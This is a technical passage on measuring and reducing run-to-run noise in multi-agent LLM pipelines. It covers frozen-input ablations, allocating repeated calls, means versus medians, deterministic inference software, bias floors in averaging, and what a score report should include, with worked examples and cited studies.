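The reruns in *CausalOdyssey* are an unusually clear example because the removed agents could not affect the ranking of diseases. The Diagnostician agent sets that ranking by reordering a list of candidates. A Verifier then checks the top-ranked disease, an Interrogator proposes another finding to look for, and a Narrator writes an explanation.

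The full pipeline put the correct disease first for 36.4% of 624 patients when the Diagnostician reordered 10 candidates, and for 43.6% when it reordered 30. Rerunning the pipeline without one of the later agents changed these rates as follows:

| Agent removed | 10 candidates | 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | −1.28 points | −1.76 points |
| Narrator | +2.40 points | +0.80 points |
| Interrogator | +0.80 points | +0.16 points |

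The true effect is zero in all six cases, and the differences come only from sampling the Diagnostician again.

The result for the Verifier with 30 candidates shows how such a difference arises. The result changed for 57 patients, with the correct disease losing first place for about 34 and gaining it for about 23. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the net change would have an SD of √57, or 7.5 patients (1.2 percentage points), so a difference of 1.76 points would not be unusual.

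A paired test over patients led to the same conclusion. None of the six differences was significant at the 5% level, and the largest had a p-value of 0.063. *CausalOdyssey* cautions that its confidence intervals, computed by resampling patients, leave out run-to-run variance. But when the runs on different patients are independent, the intervals do include it, because each patient's single result already contains run noise. The main danger is interpreting the differences without a test, or testing many agents and reporting only the largest effect.

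The six results also aren't independent, because the three in each column share one run of the full pipeline. If that run happened to be unusually good, removing any agent would appear to lower the score. Several runs of the unchanged pipeline would give a better baseline and show how large a difference can occur by chance.

### Using frozen inputs in an ablation

Freezing the upstream outputs removes this noise instead of averaging it. If the researchers had saved the Diagnostician's rankings and rerun only the later agents, all six differences would have been exactly zero. They could have found the same result without any runs by tracing which agents can affect the score.

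Freezing also helps when the removed agent does affect the score. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the proposal pipeline needs three reviewers or could use two. Assume that removing one leaves the expected scores unchanged, and that each version scores the same 100 proposals once:

| What the two versions share | Variance of the difference, per proposal | Standard error over 100 proposals |
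|---|---|---|
| Only the proposals | 39.3 | 0.63 |
| The researcher's estimates | 21.3 | 0.46 |
| The estimates and two reviewers' scores | 10.7 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the variance is 18.33 for the version with three reviewers and 21 for the version with two. Sharing the researcher's estimates removes 9 from each. In the last row, the two remaining reviewers' scores also partly cancel, and most of the remaining variance comes from the chair's noise. Without frozen inputs, reaching a standard error of 0.33 would take nearly four times as many runs.

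Both versions must use the same frozen outputs. If one version reuses a saved estimate and the other gets a new one, the estimate's noise stays in the difference. A single frozen output can be unrepresentative here too. Freezing is not valid for outputs that the removed agent can influence. For example, if the removed agent is a reviewer that can send questions back to the researcher, the researcher has to run again in both versions.

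*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports two kinds of paired comparison. The researchers drew 50 random resamples from a collection of 200 letters and used the same resamples for every method. In one comparison, they repeated the stage that discovers features in the letters for each resample on both sides. In the other, they froze that stage on both sides. They warn that the two results are not comparable because only the first includes noise from the discovery stage. A frozen comparison can detect smaller effects from a later stage, but its interval is too narrow to support a claim about how two complete systems will differ in use.

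A cache can freeze unchanged stages automatically. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a pipeline that stores every model reply under a code calculated from the prompt, the model's name, the input and the required output format. If none of these has changed, the software reuses the stored reply, so the stage returns the same output. The researchers empty the cache when they want to measure how much complete runs differ.

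Freezing a system's answers can also isolate the judge. Khoeurn and colleagues took the saved answers from one run of their five-agent system and removed only the verifier's record from the material the judge read. Some grades changed even though all 100 answers were identical. The judge's own noise might explain those changes. Grading the unchanged material twice would show how many grades change without any edit.

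## Reducing the noise and what each method costs

Once an engineer knows how much variance each agent contributes, the simplest way to reduce the noise is to call the noisy agents more than once and average their numbers. Other methods change the sampling settings, the server software or the pipeline itself. Some of these make a score more repeatable without making it more accurate.

### Where extra calls help most

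One run of the proposal example takes five calls, and the final score has an SD of 4.28 points. Extra calls lower it by different amounts, depending on which agent receives them:

| Change | Extra calls | Variance (researcher + reviewers + chair) | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.00 + 5.33 + 4.00 = 18.33 | 4.28 |
| Average three researcher estimates | 2 | 3.00 + 5.33 + 4.00 = 12.33 | 3.51 |
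| Use six reviewers | 3 | 9.00 + 2.67 + 4.00 = 15.67 | 3.96 |
| Average three chair scores | 2 | 9.00 + 5.33 + 1.33 = 15.67 | 3.96 |
| Average three complete runs | 10 | 18.33/3 = 6.11 | 2.47 |

Researcher calls lower the variance by 3.0 per call, chair calls by 1.3, and reviewer calls by 0.9. Each further call helps less, because going from n calls to n + 1 removes only 1/[n(n + 1)] of the variance that a single call contributes.

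For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when the number of calls to each agent is proportional to √(V/c), where V is the variance that one call would contribute and c is its cost. In the example, V is 9 for the researcher, 16 for a single reviewer and 4 for the chair, so with equal costs the best ratio is 3 : 4 : 2. Fifteen calls divided as five, seven and three give an SD of 2.33. Three complete runs also use fifteen calls and give an SD of 2.47, so repeating the whole pipeline is almost as precise. If a researcher call costs nine times as much as the others, perhaps because it searches the web, the best ratio becomes 1 : 4 : 2.

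### Averaging before a hand-off

Software can average estimates of 64, 70 and 76 and pass on 70, but it can't average three memos. The SD of 3.51 in the table therefore applies only when the researcher passes on just a number.

Suppose the researcher also writes a memo, and 3 of the researcher's 9 points of variance come from the estimate while the other 6 come independently from the memo's wording. If the pipeline averages three estimates but forwards only one memo, the estimate's part falls to 1 and the wording's part stays at 6, so the final SD is 4.04. The memo may also support a score of 64 when the number forwarded with it is 70.

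Another agent could merge the three memos, but it would add more noise. Passing on all three gives the reviewers a longer input, which may change their average score. Averaging the final scores of complete runs avoids both problems, because each reviewer still reads one ordinary memo and the averaging reduces noise from every step of the run.

Averaging early has an advantage when the next agent responds nonlinearly to its input. In the earlier example of an agent that checks an estimated cost against a budget, noise in the estimate lowered the average score by 3.6 points. Averaging three estimates first would cut this loss to 1.2 points. Averaging the final scores of three complete runs would leave it at 3.6, because every run has the same expected loss.

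### Means, medians and trimmed means

The best way to combine repeated numbers depends on the shape of the noise. The table compares the mean and the median of three independent calls:

| Noise in one call | SD of one call | SD of the mean | SD of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 6.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 70 or 75, equally likely | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 70 in 96% of calls, 85 in 4% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

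The median of three calls helps with rare jumps because at least two of the calls must jump to change it. When two values are equally likely, the median of any odd number of calls is as noisy as a single call.

The median can also have a different expected value from the mean. In the last row, the mean averages 70.6 and the median 70.1. If the jumps are mistakes, the median is probably the better choice. But if the agent occasionally notices a real strength that it usually misses, the median discards that information.

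A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. With three calls it equals the median, and with ten it still uses eight of the values.

### Ten forecasts and a supervisor

These rules performed almost equally in a forecasting system that Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIA Forecaster*. Several agents search the news independently, and each estimates the probability of an event. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

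They tested two sets of methods on the same questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark:

| Final forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random (first comparison) | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Trimmed mean of ten | 0.1142 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| One forecast chosen at random (second comparison) | 0.1199 |
| A model selects one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model merges the ten | 0.1168 |
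| A supervisor agent searches again | 0.1125 |

The model that merged the forecasts did worse than the plain mean. Alur and colleagues concluded from its written reasoning that such models give too much weight to outliers. The supervisor agent instead identifies disagreements between the ten forecasts and searches for facts that could settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor reports high confidence, and the mean otherwise.

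The supervisor's lead over the mean is 0.0015, slightly less than the difference between the two single-forecast scores. A mean of ten forecasts varies much less than a single forecast, so this small lead could still be real.

These comparisons measure accuracy, not run-to-run spread. In another test, Alur and colleagues resampled 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 prediction-market questions. The Brier score improved sharply as the number of forecasts rose from one to five, then slightly from five to 15. Their plotted intervals show how much the benchmark's average score varies, not how much the forecasts for one question vary.

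The Brier scores allow a rough estimate of that variation. If the ten forecasts are independent, one forecast should score worse than their mean by nine tenths of the run-to-run variance. The differences of 0.0042 and 0.0059 imply an SD of about 7 to 8 percentage points per forecast. With that much noise, averaging infinitely many forecasts would lower the Brier score only to about 0.1134. If the supervisor's 0.1125 isn't due to chance, part of its gain must come from better forecasts and not only from less noise.

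A step that improves accuracy can also make forecasts less repeatable. The system's last step pushes probabilities away from 50% by multiplying their log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by √3. Applied to the mean of ten, this improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. It also makes forecasts near 50% vary about 1.7 times as much from run to run, although it reduces the variation near 95% to about a fifth of its original size.

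### Lower temperatures and fixed seeds

A lower temperature reduces noise but can also change the average answer. Suppose an agent returns 70 in 60% of calls and 90 in the other 40%, giving an average of 78 and an SD of 9.8. If the choice depends on a single token, the agent always returns 70 at temperature 0. This removes the noise but lowers the average by 8 points, and the calculation doesn't show whether 70 or 78 is closer to the truth. When the model writes a long analysis first, choosing the most likely token at each step may not lead to the most common final number.

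In practice, the average may change little, as it did for the essay scores that Sunkavalli collected. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested temperature on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. Four models answered in teams of ten. The middle half of a team's answers typically spanned a factor of about 1.3 at a temperature of 0.4 and 2.7 at 1.0, yet the error of the team's average changed by only about 1% or less. A lower temperature may therefore bring little benefit when many calls are averaged.

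A seed is the starting value for the software's random number generator. With the same seed and input, the software makes the same random choices, provided that the model's probabilities are identical. In the example, an agent with a fixed seed would always return 70 or always return 90, depending on the seed. Repeated runs would show no noise, but the number would be as arbitrary as one from a single unseeded call. Averaged over possible seeds, its squared error would be the same as that of the unseeded call.

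Fixed seeds can also prevent averaging from reducing noise if every call uses the same one. Three calls with the same seed and input return the same number, and three reviewers with identical prompts and the same seed behave like one reviewer. An engineer can get a repeatable average by giving each call its own seed and saving the seeds.

### Making the server's arithmetic repeatable

Even at temperature 0 or with a fixed seed, answers can vary because rounding depends on how many requests a server handles together. Batch-invariant software splits and orders the sums for a request the same way, whatever else the server is processing.

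For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were the same.

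In a separate speed test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the usual software.

Server programs soon added a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode slows SGLang, a program for running language models, by an average of 34% in the faster two of three implementations. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. SGLang also accepts a separate seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable above temperature 0. Because of the slowdown, LMSYS recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

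vLLM, another server program, supports the same combination of batch invariance and seeds. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta version. The page lists tested open-weight models from several developers, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b.

The slowdown can be much larger than 34% when requests share a server. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together in SGLang. The server produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode, but about 415 when one of the requests needed a repeatable answer, because the slower method applied to all 11. Their alternative generates tokens at normal speed and then recalculates them in blocks of a fixed size. If a token differs, the software returns to the last matching token and continues from there. Only the requests that need repeatable answers are checked this way.

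*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that batch-invariant software reduced the number of tokens per second by up to 74%. Its method avoids most of this loss by processing each prompt separately and then filling every batch to the same size with dummy entries. This gave 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant software, with identical answers in the tests. These slowdowns were measured on different models, hardware and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the programs.

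Zhao and colleagues guarantee repeatability only for the same hardware, software, number format and division of the model among processors, so an upgrade could change an answer that had stayed the same for months. A pipeline that searches the live web can also receive new material between runs, and no server setting prevents that.

### Settings that commercial models accept

Several leading commercial models don't let users lower the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the settings for temperature and top_p (which restricts the draw to the most likely tokens) unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The guide doesn't mention a seed.

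Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top_p and the similar setting top_k, and says that some values cause an error.

Users of these models can still average repeated calls or change the pipeline. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own server can also control the temperature, seed and arithmetic.

### Changing the pipeline

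Some design changes remove a source of noise instead of averaging it. The evidence for them varies:

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Combine scores in code | Tested for accuracy in forecasting |
| Split an estimate into factors and multiply them in code | Tested on Fermi problems, with worse results |
| Fix the search plan | Indirect evidence from logs and forecasting |
| Use a finer scale | Calculation only |
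| Apply the cut-off after averaging | Calculation only |

In the proposal example, a formula could replace the chair and average the reviewers' scores. This would remove the chair's variance of 4, lower the SD from 4.28 to 3.79, and require one fewer call. The pipeline would also lose any useful judgment the chair adds. In the forecasting test, the plain mean was more accurate than the model that merged the forecasts.

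Code does not help if the model chooses the wrong inputs. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models break each Fermi problem into factors, which software then multiplied. Compared with direct estimates, the average error of a team of three grew by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the spread of answers to each question grew severalfold. Each factor was an uncertain estimate, so the product combined several errors. The chair's task is different because it averages numbers that already exist.

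A fixed search plan would stop runs from diverging through their choice of searches, the most common first difference between runs in the logs that Gupta and colleagues studied. But we can't tell from those logs how much a fixed plan would help, and it could add bias by missing the same evidence in every run. Alur and colleagues report that agents that choose each search after reading earlier results forecast far better than systems with less flexible searches.

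A finer scale reduces the effects of rounding if the agent uses the extra values. In the earlier example of an estimate that centres on 72.5, rounding to the nearest 5 raised the SD from 1 to 2.5. Rounding to the nearest whole number would raise it to only about 1.04. Coarse rounding can also shift the average. If the estimate centres on 71, the average of many answers rounded to the nearest 5 is 70.3.

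When a pipeline repeats its runs, it should average the scores before applying a cut-off. In the earlier example with a pass mark of 70, a single run rejects the proposal that averages 72 about 32% of the time. A majority vote of three runs rejects it 24% of the time, and an average of three scores rejects it 21% of the time. With nine runs, the figures are 13% for the vote and 8% for the average. The vote does worse because it counts a score of 69 the same as a score of 55. However, if rare jumps cause most of the noise, a vote can be safer for the same reason that a median can.

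### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging cannot correct a mistake that a model repeats in every call. Suppose a model's answers to question j have an average error of b_j, and each answer also has random noise u with a mean of zero and a variance of σ_j². The error of the mean of N answers is b_j plus the mean of the noise. Squaring this gives b_j², the square of the mean noise, and a cross term that averages zero. The expected squared error is therefore

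b_j² + σ_j²/N.

As N grows, the error averaged over all questions approaches the mean of b_j², called the bias floor. This floor is the square of the model's mean bias plus the variance of its bias across questions, so it can be high even if overestimates and underestimates cancel across the benchmark.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured both b_j and the noise for ten open-weight models on 529 Fermi problems. They expressed errors in orders of magnitude and combined answers with the geometric mean, which averages their logarithms. Typically, b_j was about 2.01 orders of magnitude and the noise had an SD of 0.75. With these values, a single answer has an expected squared error of 2.01² + 0.75², or 4.60. Combining thirty answers reduces it to 4.06, and adding more cannot bring it below 4.04.

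Averaging thirty answers reduces the standard deviation from noise by 82% but the typical error by only about 6%, because the study found that bias accounted for about 87% of the squared error. Some of the benchmark's reference answers are implausible, but bias still accounted for 82% after the researchers removed 144 suspicious questions.

The errors of two answers from the same model had an intraclass correlation of 0.70 to 0.95, depending on the model, calculated across questions rather than between runs on one question. Because this is a correlation of errors, not scores, a high value means that the model repeats its mistakes.

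The researchers' larger study, *Shared Item-Level Error*, makes this distinction directly, using 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models. Across questions, the median intraclass correlation of errors was 0.906. After the researchers subtracted the average error for each question and run, the remaining errors on the same question had correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. The repeated calls were therefore practically independent, as the averaging formula requires. Teams of thirty still reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Without bias on individual questions, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

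The 1.7% and the earlier 6% are not directly comparable, because the studies used different sets of models and prompts and limited extreme errors differently. The benefit also depends on the task. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, one model's error fell by 21.7% with thirty answers, but the median model's fell by only 2.1%.

Letting the agents discuss their answers did not remove the bias either. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of five read each other's answers and revise their own twice. The spread within a team fell by 93%, but the variance of the bias between questions fell by only 0.9%. The final error was 2.1% lower than for a single answer and took fifteen times as much generation. The narrow spread within a team also doesn't show that a second discussion would reach the same number.

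Different models can cancel part of each other's bias. In the smaller study, a team of five models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, had an error 26% lower than its average member's and also beat its best member. In the larger study, mixing five similarly accurate models reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that used only one of the models. The mixed team's lead over the best of those teams was too small to distinguish from zero. Mixing models can make the result worse if they differ greatly in accuracy.

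All the models in these studies were open-weight, with at most 72 billion parameters and limited room to reason, so the balance between bias and noise may differ for leading commercial models. An engineer with reference answers can measure this balance for any agent by making several calls (N) per item. The variance between calls estimates σ_j². To estimate b_j², the engineer subtracts σ_j²/N from the squared error of the calls' mean. For example, if the mean of five calls misses by 8 points and single calls have an SD of 6, the estimate of b_j² is 64 − 36/5 = 56.8, or a bias of about 7.5 points. One item gives only a rough estimate, so the engineer should average the estimates of b_j² over many items before taking the square root.

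## Reporting a score from a multi-agent pipeline

A reader who sees only a score of 72 can't tell whether the next run would return 71 or 60. To answer that question, and to let others check the result, a report should include:

1. The mean score, the number of items and the number of runs per item.
2. The SD between runs, pooled across items if there are several.
3. An interval for the mean, and whether it applies to the same items or to new ones.
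4. The number of failed runs, their causes and how the mean treats them.
5. The exact version of every model, including any judge, and the dates of the runs.
6. The prompts, tools and decoding settings, such as temperature, seeds and reasoning effort.
7. Any frozen or cached outputs.
8. Each agent's contribution to the variance, or the words "not measured".
9. A file with the score of every item in every run, including failures.

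The file matters because nobody can recover individual scores from a mean and an SD. With the file, another researcher can recalculate the interval, compare a second system item by item, or check whether a few items cause most of the noise.

### Two model reports

The reports below use invented results for the proposal-scoring pipeline. The first covers one proposal and the second a benchmark.

| | One proposal | 100 proposals |
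|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 72 | 64.3 |
| Runs | 11 started, 10 returned a score | 5 per proposal; 494 of 500 returned a score |
| SD between runs | 4.4 (95% interval 3.0 to 8.0) | 4.3, pooled (95% interval 4.0 to 4.6) |
| 95% interval for the mean | 69 to 75 | 63.9 to 64.7 for these proposals; 61.9 to 66.7 for new ones |
| Likely result of one more run | 62 to 82 | Average of 63.4 to 65.2 on these proposals |
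| Failures | 1 timeout, excluded | 6 timeouts, excluded; counting them as 0 gives a mean of 63.5 |
| Pass mark of 70 | Passed in 7 of 10 runs | 33 proposals pass in an average run |
| Models | Model A, version of 1 October 2026, for all agents | Same |
| Dates | 2 November 2026 | 3–6 November 2026 |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, no fixed seeds; prompts and tools attached | Same |
| Frozen or cached outputs | None | None |
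| Variance by agent | Researcher 9.0, reviewers 5.3, chair 4.0 | Not measured |
| Individual scores | 65, 67, 69, 70, 71, 73, 74, 76, 76, 79 | In the attached file |

For the single proposal, the interval for the mean is 72 ± 2.26 × 4.4/√10. The multiplier is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96 because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the SD. The likely range for one more run is 72 ± 2.26 × 4.4 × √(1 + 1/10), which includes the noise of the new run as well as the uncertainty in the mean.

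The variance by agent comes from a separate nested experiment with 50 researcher estimates, two sets of reviewers' scores per estimate and two chair calls per set. The standard errors are about 2.7 for the researcher's contribution, 1.5 for the reviewers' and 0.6 for the chair's. The experiment takes 550 calls, the same number as 110 complete runs, so the variance by agent will often have to be reported as "not measured".

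### Decimals and differences

A common convention is to round the standard error to one or two significant digits and the mean to the same decimal place. The single proposal's mean has a standard error of 1.4, so 72 is precise enough. The benchmark's mean should have one decimal place if it describes only these 100 proposals, because its standard error is then 0.19. It should be rounded to 64 if it is an estimate for new proposals, because its standard error is then 1.22.

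The score of a single run needs no decimals. Rounding to the nearest multiple of u adds about u²/12 to the variance, averaged over many scores. Rounding to whole numbers raises the SD only from 4.28 to 4.29, and rounding to the nearest 5 raises it to about 4.5. The data file should still contain the unrounded scores, because averages over many runs can be precise enough for small differences to matter.

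The SD also limits which differences are worth reporting. If two proposals have k runs each, noise alone would produce a gap between their average scores larger than 1.96 × 4.28 × √(2/k) in only 5% of cases. That threshold is about 12 points for one run each, 5.3 for five and 2.7 for twenty. Near the middle of a ranking of 100 proposals, adjacent scores would be only about 0.3 points apart, so publishing three or four broad groups would be more accurate than publishing ranks.

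### When one run is enough

One run is enough when the difference that matters is much larger than the noise. The score should be about two SDs from a fixed pass mark, and two single-run scores should be about 2.8 SDs apart.

With an SD of 4.28 and a pass mark of 70, a funder can accept a single run's result if the score is below about 61 or above about 79. Only the proposals in between need more runs, which would be about 45 of the 100 in the benchmark.

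The SD has to come from earlier repeated runs, because a single run cannot provide one. An SD from a different model version or a much easier set of items may be too low. The two-SD rule also assumes roughly normal noise, so it doesn't account for rare jumps or a branch the pipeline seldom takes.

A single run of a whole benchmark can be enough to estimate the average score, even when individual scores are noisy. One run over the 100 proposals gives an average with a standard error of 0.43 points, enough to detect a 3-point change on those proposals. One run doesn't show which individual decisions would change.

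### One run, the average, the best run or every run

An applicant whose proposal goes through the pipeline once needs the SD or the range in which a single result is likely to fall. A researcher estimating the pipeline's average score needs the standard error.

For pass-or-fail results, the choice of summary can change the headline number:

| Summary of five runs | Proposals that pass |
|---|---|
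| Pass in at least one run | 48 |
| Average number per run | 33 |
| Pass in every run | 19 |

The average is suited to comparing systems and estimating total results over many uses. The every-run figure is suited to cases where a single failure would be serious, or where two identical applications must get the same answer. The at-least-one figure is useful when users can easily recognise a good result, such as when a programmer runs tests on several versions of a program. The last two figures depend on the number of runs, so a report must give that number with them.

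A funder has no such test for a proposal's score. The best of ten runs of the same proposal would average 6.6 points above the long-run mean.

Choosing the best of several system variants inflates a score in the same way. Before launching Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between two models' answers, and published only the highest-scoring one, according to research cited in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The paper estimates the gain from this practice if judge models replaced the voters on 4,676 comparisons. With one judge and one prompt, noise alone would add 56 points to the best variant's rating. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce this to 32 points. A report should therefore give the number of variants tested as well as the number of runs.

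### What run-to-run intervals leave out

Repeated runs of one configuration can't show how much the average would change with other items, prompts or judges. Messing estimated these effects for AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judge models decided whether 141 chatbot answers were safe. Messing tested each judge with every combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures, and repeated each combination eight times.

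| Source | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Overall differences between judges | 43.8% |
| Choice of items | 20.8% |
| Judges' disagreement about particular items | 16.7% |
| Effects of wording that differ between judges | 12.4% |
| Repeated calls | Under 0.5% |

In this design, an interval that accounted for only the noise from repeated calls would be less than a tenth as wide as one that accounted for every source. The low share for repeated calls may not apply to a multi-agent pipeline, because most of the answers here were plainly safe and each judge gave a short yes-or-no verdict, which left little room for noise.

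The shares of variance also depend on whether they describe an average or a single verdict. An earlier version of the paper found that disagreement about particular items made up the largest share of the variance in single verdicts, at 43.9%. Averaging over many items reduces the effect of this disagreement, but not the effect of a judge that is too strict in general.

Messing separates noise that shrinks with more data from sensitivity to design choices, such as the judge and the prompt. A larger sample can make an interval more misleading. In a simulation with Chatbot Arena data, 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of one configuration. Across several applications, standard errors based on a single configuration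 were 53% to 70% too small.

Some published leaderboards use even narrower intervals. The intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents that work in a command line, include only the spread between reruns, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. OpenAI similarly warns that intervals in its own system cards can be too narrow when only the attempts at each problem are resampled.

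A report can avoid this misunderstanding by stating what its interval covers, for example "reruns of this configuration on these 100 proposals". Bias needs a separate entry that gives the error against reference answers, if there are any.

### Publishing the ICC beside accuracy

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* proposes publishing every accuracy figure with its interval and an ICC. It also proposes an "Evaluation Card" that lists the versions of the benchmark and agent, the number of trials, the method for generating seeds, the scoring rules and known limitations. The abstract also recommends reporting within-question variance, but the reporting formula lists a between-question standard error instead.

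The variance within questions should be in the report, because the ICC alone can give the wrong impression. The researchers ran two models with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The last row below follows from the two rows above it:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6% | 44.2% |
| ICC | 0.304 | 0.629 |
| Variance between questions | 0.019 | 0.160 |
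| Variance within questions | 0.04 | 0.09 |

GPT-5's results on the same question varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's, although the paper interprets GPT-5's higher ICC as greater consistency. GPT-5's ICC was higher because its success rate varied far more from question to question. GPT-4o failed on almost every attempt, which left little room for either kind of variation. The paper's rule that an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises is therefore unreliable.

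The estimated ICC also depends on the number of trials. GPT-4o's ICC on these questions was 0.428 with two trials and 0.304 with 64. The paper's formula omits the noise correction used in the earlier calculation for four proposals, so it overestimates the ICC when there are few trials.

The proposal's formula for the accuracy interval also needs correcting. It pools all the trials as if they were independent, which would give an interval of about ±1.4 percentage points for GPT-4o on the 53 easiest questions. The paper's table gives ±8.7 points, which matches the correct calculation for new questions.

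The analysis covers only right-or-wrong answers. The researchers didn't test how consistently the grading model scored those answers, so its noise may be part of the reported variance. For a numerical score, the pooled SD in points is easier to interpret than an ICC.

### Measured and assumed stability

A report should make clear whether its reliability figures come from real repeated runs. *AgentR* (Samanta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that analyses a research abstract, writes search queries and scores papers for relevance. The pipeline scored each of 43 papers only once, and the researchers then simulated 2,000 rounds of repeated scoring by adding assumed noise to those scores. They report ICCs of 0.877 to 0.919 for three scores, which would normally indicate good repeatability, but these values come from the simulation and not from repeated runs.

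The reported ICC depends largely on how much noise the simulation assumes. One score rates how directly a paper competes with the user's project, from 0 to 10. Its SD across papers was 1.87, so the reported ICC of 0.877 corresponds to simulated noise with an SD of about 0.7. Doubling the noise SD would lower the ICC to about 0.64, and halving it would raise the ICC to 0.97. The single set of scores cannot establish which amount of noise is correct. Samanta and colleagues call the values preliminary and say that repeated live runs are still needed.

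### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance recommends repeated runs but gives evaluators little help with multi-agent pipelines. The most direct recommendation is in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to run several trials per item, choose the number according to their budget, and publish standard errors or intervals. It also advises them to keep full logs of the tested model and any judge, and to record the model version, provider, settings and code version. The document excludes evaluations of agents from its scope, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

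The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and covers both language models and agent systems. Comments closed on March 31, and no final version appears to have been released by early December.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results. The Princeton researchers, who run each task five times in their own work, want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and want reports to include each task's variance across runs. They also warn against using a single run as proof of reliable performance.

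NIST's separate guidance on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, as NIST's *New Report* explains. The two intervals in the 100-proposal report reflect the same distinction. NIST also advises evaluators to disclose the assumptions behind their statistical model.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides draft NIST templates for documenting datasets and models. It leaves complete AI systems, which include multi-agent pipelines, to future work because documentation practices for them are less mature.
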